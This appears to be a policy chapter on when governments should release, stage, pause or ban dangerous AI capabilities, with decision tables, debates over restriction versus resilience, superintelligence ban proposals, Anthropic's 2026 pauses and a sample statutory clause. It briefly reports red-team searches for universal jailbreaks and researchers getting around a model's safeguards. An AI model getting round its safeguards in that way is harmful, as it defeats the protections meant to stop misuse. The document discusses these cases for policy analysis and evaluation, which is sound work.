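The two-period example had three options: release, pause and ban. A government often has a fourth, a *staged release*, in which the developer lets some people use a capability before others and can still withdraw their access. Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners.

The table below keeps the example's assumptions that the capability has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that a pause reveals whether it is. The worst harm is the harm a dangerous capability would do in each period without defenses, as a multiple of its benefit.

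| Coverage now | Coverage expected by the end of a pause | Worst harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50 times the benefit | Release |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 times the benefit | Staged release to low-risk users, pause for everyone else |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 times the benefit | Pause if its chance of lapsing is below 37.5%, otherwise ban |
| 0 | 0 | 50 times the benefit | Pause if its chance of lapsing is below 18%, otherwise ban |
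| 0.9 | 0.9 | 500 times the benefit | Pause if its chance of lapsing is below 18%, otherwise ban |
| 0 | 0.5 | 500 times the benefit | Pause if its chance of lapsing is below about 4%, otherwise ban |

Coverage of 0.9 justifies release when the worst harm is 50 times the benefit, but when the worst harm is 500 times the benefit, release at that coverage loses 4 per period on average. A developer therefore needs an estimate of the worst harm as well as a coverage figure to justify release.

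Staged release makes sense when some users are much safer than others. At coverage of 0.5, the average user is expected to cause 2.5 units of harm for every unit of benefit, so early access is worthwhile only for people who are less than two-fifths as dangerous as the average user. A developer can probably find such people among software maintainers and hospital security teams.

If officials can't tell whether coverage is 0.5 or 0.9, they should act as though it were 0.5. Releasing when coverage is actually 0.5 loses 1.5 per period, while waiting when it is actually 0.9 gives up only 0.5.

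### Withholding what favors attackers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a simpler rule, that governments should let a technology spread widely if it favors defenders and withhold it if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would withhold AI that can help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Operators of power and water systems may leave software unpatched for years because they can't interrupt the service, because the software's developer has gone out of business, or because other equipment works only with the old version. Google's Chrome browser is much less exposed to attack because it updates itself often.

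That contrast also makes the rule hard to apply. The same flaw-finding system may favor the defenders of Chrome and the attackers of a water company, so a government can't give it a single label. The government can judge the system by its worst use, or it can limit access to some users, which works only while the developer controls the weights.

Toner's point about falling costs suggests that withholding a capability will become harder over time. Hendrycks and colleagues have little confidence in the alternative, a voluntary moratorium on AI development. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and without verification each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

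This is a strong objection to a pause on training, but it applies less to a pause on release, because a rival can hide a training run but not the publication of a model's weights. A pause on release would still not stop a government from building the capability and keeping it for itself.

### Resilience or restriction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments put too much hope in restrictions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that attempts to keep AI capabilities from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, the AI companies. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat them. Resilience spreads defenses across society, so it helps wherever the danger comes from.

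They also worry that one restriction would lead to others. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading would have to restrict those models too, and perhaps license each new release. They ask people who propose restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

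Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is automated testing software. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws faster than any person could, by feeding software unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download them, and they have become mainly a tool for defenders. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because Claude Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building attacks, which fuzzers don't do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful too. For example, 15-year-olds could for a time knock leading shopping sites offline.

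The two camps agree more than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan say that limiting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and Hendrycks and colleagues say much the same about critical infrastructure. The two camps disagree mostly about how valuable a few extra months are.

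The value of a short restriction depends on how long the defense takes. Kapoor and Narayanan are right about a defense that takes two months, which extra time would not improve, and largely right about one that takes five years. But a short restriction can be very valuable when the defense takes about a year.

For biology, they recommend acting on the later steps of an attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. DNA suppliers are a chokepoint too, but adding a second chokepoint that doesn't depend on the AI companies is a real gain.

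Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have neglected resilience. It requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organizations to act, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This makes restrictions appealing, but it is also a reason to expect resilience to arrive late. Estimates of coverage at the end of a pause should therefore allow for the usual government delays.

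### Prohibitions with conditions for lifting them

Campaigners for a pause are more pessimistic about the balance between offense and defense. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* accepts that digital signatures could help against fake media and that most people who look for software flaws are defenders. But it concludes that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity and biology, and that nobody can prepare for technologies that a much smarter AI might invent. Its advice is "let's not build this technology in the first place".

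That argument supports a ban more than a pause, despite the group's name, because nobody can say which defense would end the restriction if the danger is unknown. The argument is also much stronger for AI far beyond human ability than for a system that finds software flaws, where defenders know roughly what they have to repair.

The best-known proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition should not be lifted before there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can develop superintelligence safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and political figures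 from the left and the right, had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the call, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. In the terms used here it is a ban, because officials may lift the prohibition only once two conditions are met, and even then they would have to decide to lift it. The prohibition is therefore very unlikely to lapse by neglect, which is appropriate if the worst harm is human extinction.

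The conditions are loose, because nobody has said what share of scientists makes a broad consensus or who would count them. Public support is easier to measure, and the institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% had supported the current lack of regulation, but the rest did not necessarily oppose a race.

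On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Banning the gravest danger and pausing lesser ones fits the table well, but only if the bill's definitions clearly separate them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

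In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a similar ban, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaigner Andrea Miotti thinks governments should not wait for another warning shot to act (Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). This is reasonable when the harm would be irreparable, because the next incident might be the one that causes it.

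A ban can also weaken defense. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws by using a model that a ban on development would have prevented. Companies also have little reason to pay for protection against a product that nobody may sell. A ban on release alone avoids the first problem, because selected defenders can still use the model. Solving the second requires public money. The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria handled both problems by leaving research on detection and treatment open.

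### How Anthropic ended one pause and began another

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 are a good test of a conditional pause, because the company wrote the condition, judged whether its safeguards met it, and later imposed a second one. In April it hoped to release models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". On June 9, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said its safeguards were now robust enough and released Fable 5.

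Anthropic had some evidence that its safeguards worked. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, and found none. One partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also deliberately made the safeguards broad, sending requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

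However, AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. That may be a sensible goal, but most people would take "reliable prevention" to mean something stronger. The April condition was vague enough to fit either standard.

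If the condition is vague, people may suspect that the promised defenses are a pretext for a release the company wanted anyway. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after considering no existing safeguards sufficient. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards. The improvements look real, but outsiders had no agreed standard for checking that confidence. Three days later, the government shut off access after Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards.

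The condition also left out repairs to other people's software. Had it depended on those, Anthropic could not have released Fable 5 in June.

In his essay of November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had again paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Separately, the company postponed training its next model from November to January and may delay it further if it is not satisfied with its progress.

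Anthropic gave something up by making these decisions, which makes them more credible than a promise. But the company still sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes to inspire in its competitors "woefully inadequate". In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked how anyone could tell the training delay from an ordinary gap between two models. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is possible, but a law should not depend on an employee coming forward.

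Competition also limits how long one company will wait. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, two six-week delays would use up nearly all of it. A law that binds every US company would remove much of that pressure, although it would not cover Chinese developers.

### Ending a pause on defensive progress

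A better condition would measure defenses in use, such as the share of hospitals running a patch, rather than the number of patches written, which a developer can raise without protecting anyone. Officials should also set a minimum for each important group, since the average could be 90% even if almost nobody in one sector has installed anything.

The law has to name who certifies the result. Amodei suggests that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to that of its employees. Such evaluators can judge a developer's classifiers, but they can't see whether a water company has updated its computers. A certifier needs evidence from both the developer and the owners of the computers, and neither should be able to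 choose which evidence the certifier sees.

Publishing that evidence carries a risk, because a list of unpatched hospitals would be very useful to attackers. The certifier could instead publish totals for each sector and show the details only to auditors.

The restriction should include a rule for missing evidence. If the pause ends whenever officials fail to finish their report, anyone who wants a release has a reason to obstruct the report. The pause should therefore continue by default when defenses are poor, because letting it lapse through neglect would then do more damage than leaving a ban in place through neglect. But a pause that continues whenever evidence is missing can become an unintended ban. Requiring officials to publish a decision every six months, and letting a court order them to make one, would reduce that risk without forcing a release.

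The defensive work also needs money from the start. At DARPA's cost of about $6,600 per patched flaw, writing patches for the 4,866 open-source reports that were waiting in November would cost about $32 million, less than a third of the credits Anthropic offered its partners to search for flaws. The full cost would be higher, because DARPA's figure leaves out the people who review and install patches, but it would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

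A condition of this kind changes developers' incentives. Amodei says he is more enthusiastic about pauses tied to safeguards than about limits on computing power, because such pauses give companies a reason to build safer technology. If a release depends on hospitals installing patches, the developer also has a reason to help pay for the installation. The same incentive could tempt it to pressure the certifier, so its payments should go into a common fund that it doesn't control.

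Meeting the condition should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they comply with AI legislation. This liability would still give a developer a reason to wait if it privately doubts the official coverage figure.

### Countries with weaker defenses

A government will tend to measure coverage at home, but a released capability can do harm anywhere. Suppose coverage is 0.9 in the country that decides and 0.2 in poorer countries, which would suffer 40% of the potential harm. Average coverage, weighted by potential harm, is then 0.62. A release that looks justified at home could therefore do more harm than good worldwide.

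The gap is realistic, since a similar one occurred in the first year of COVID-19 vaccination. Patches and DNA-screening software are easier to share than vaccines because copies cost almost nothing, but someone still has to install them, notice an attack and restore the service. A country with few security specialists or electrical engineers may take far longer to recover from the same attack.

Selling the model only in well-defended countries would not solve this, since attackers can strike across borders. Requiring every country to be protected first would be too strict. That condition might never be met, and poorer countries would lose the capability's benefits, including better medicines, without having had a say.

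A more practical condition would cover a short list of services abroad, such as hospitals, electricity and payment systems, in countries that agree to take part. The fund that pays for repairs at home could pay for these too. Governments of poorer countries should help choose the list, because they know which failures would harm their people most. Even this would not be enough for a contagious pathogen, because an outbreak in an unprotected country could soon reach everyone else.

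### A sample clause

A pause on releasing AI systems that find software flaws and build attacks might include this clause:

> No one may release a covered model to the public until the Agency certifies, based on its own random checks, that at least 90% of essential systems in every listed sector have installed fixes for the serious flaws the model found in them. The Agency must publish a decision every six months. If evidence is missing or incomplete, the prohibition continues. Developers of covered models must pay into a fund for these checks and for repairs that owners cannot afford.

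The law would define a covered model by its score on a stated test and list the sectors. It would also let the Agency give approved defenders access during the pause, because they have to look for flaws before they can fix them.

The clause could fail if the search is shallow. Suppose an essential system has 1,000 flaws, the developer searches briefly and finds 100, and the owners fix those 100. The system would pass, but if attackers later use the model at full strength and find 500 flaws at random, about 450 of those will still be open. To prevent this, the Agency should run the search itself, with as much computing power as a well-funded attacker could buy, and repeat it until it turns up few new serious flaws.

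The prohibition could also fail if a developer in another country publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Attackers would then have the capability, while defenders without approved access would still be limited to weaker tools than the law could have given them. An emergency review would help, but ending the pause automatically would create a loophole, because companies would have a strong incentive to call a foreign model equivalent. In June, for example, Anthropic could truthfully say that weaker models reproduced what Amazon had found, although Mythos 5 remained better at finding and exploiting flaws. The Agency should therefore compare the models itself, across the full range of tasks, and offer access to every legitimate defender while it decides about everyone else.
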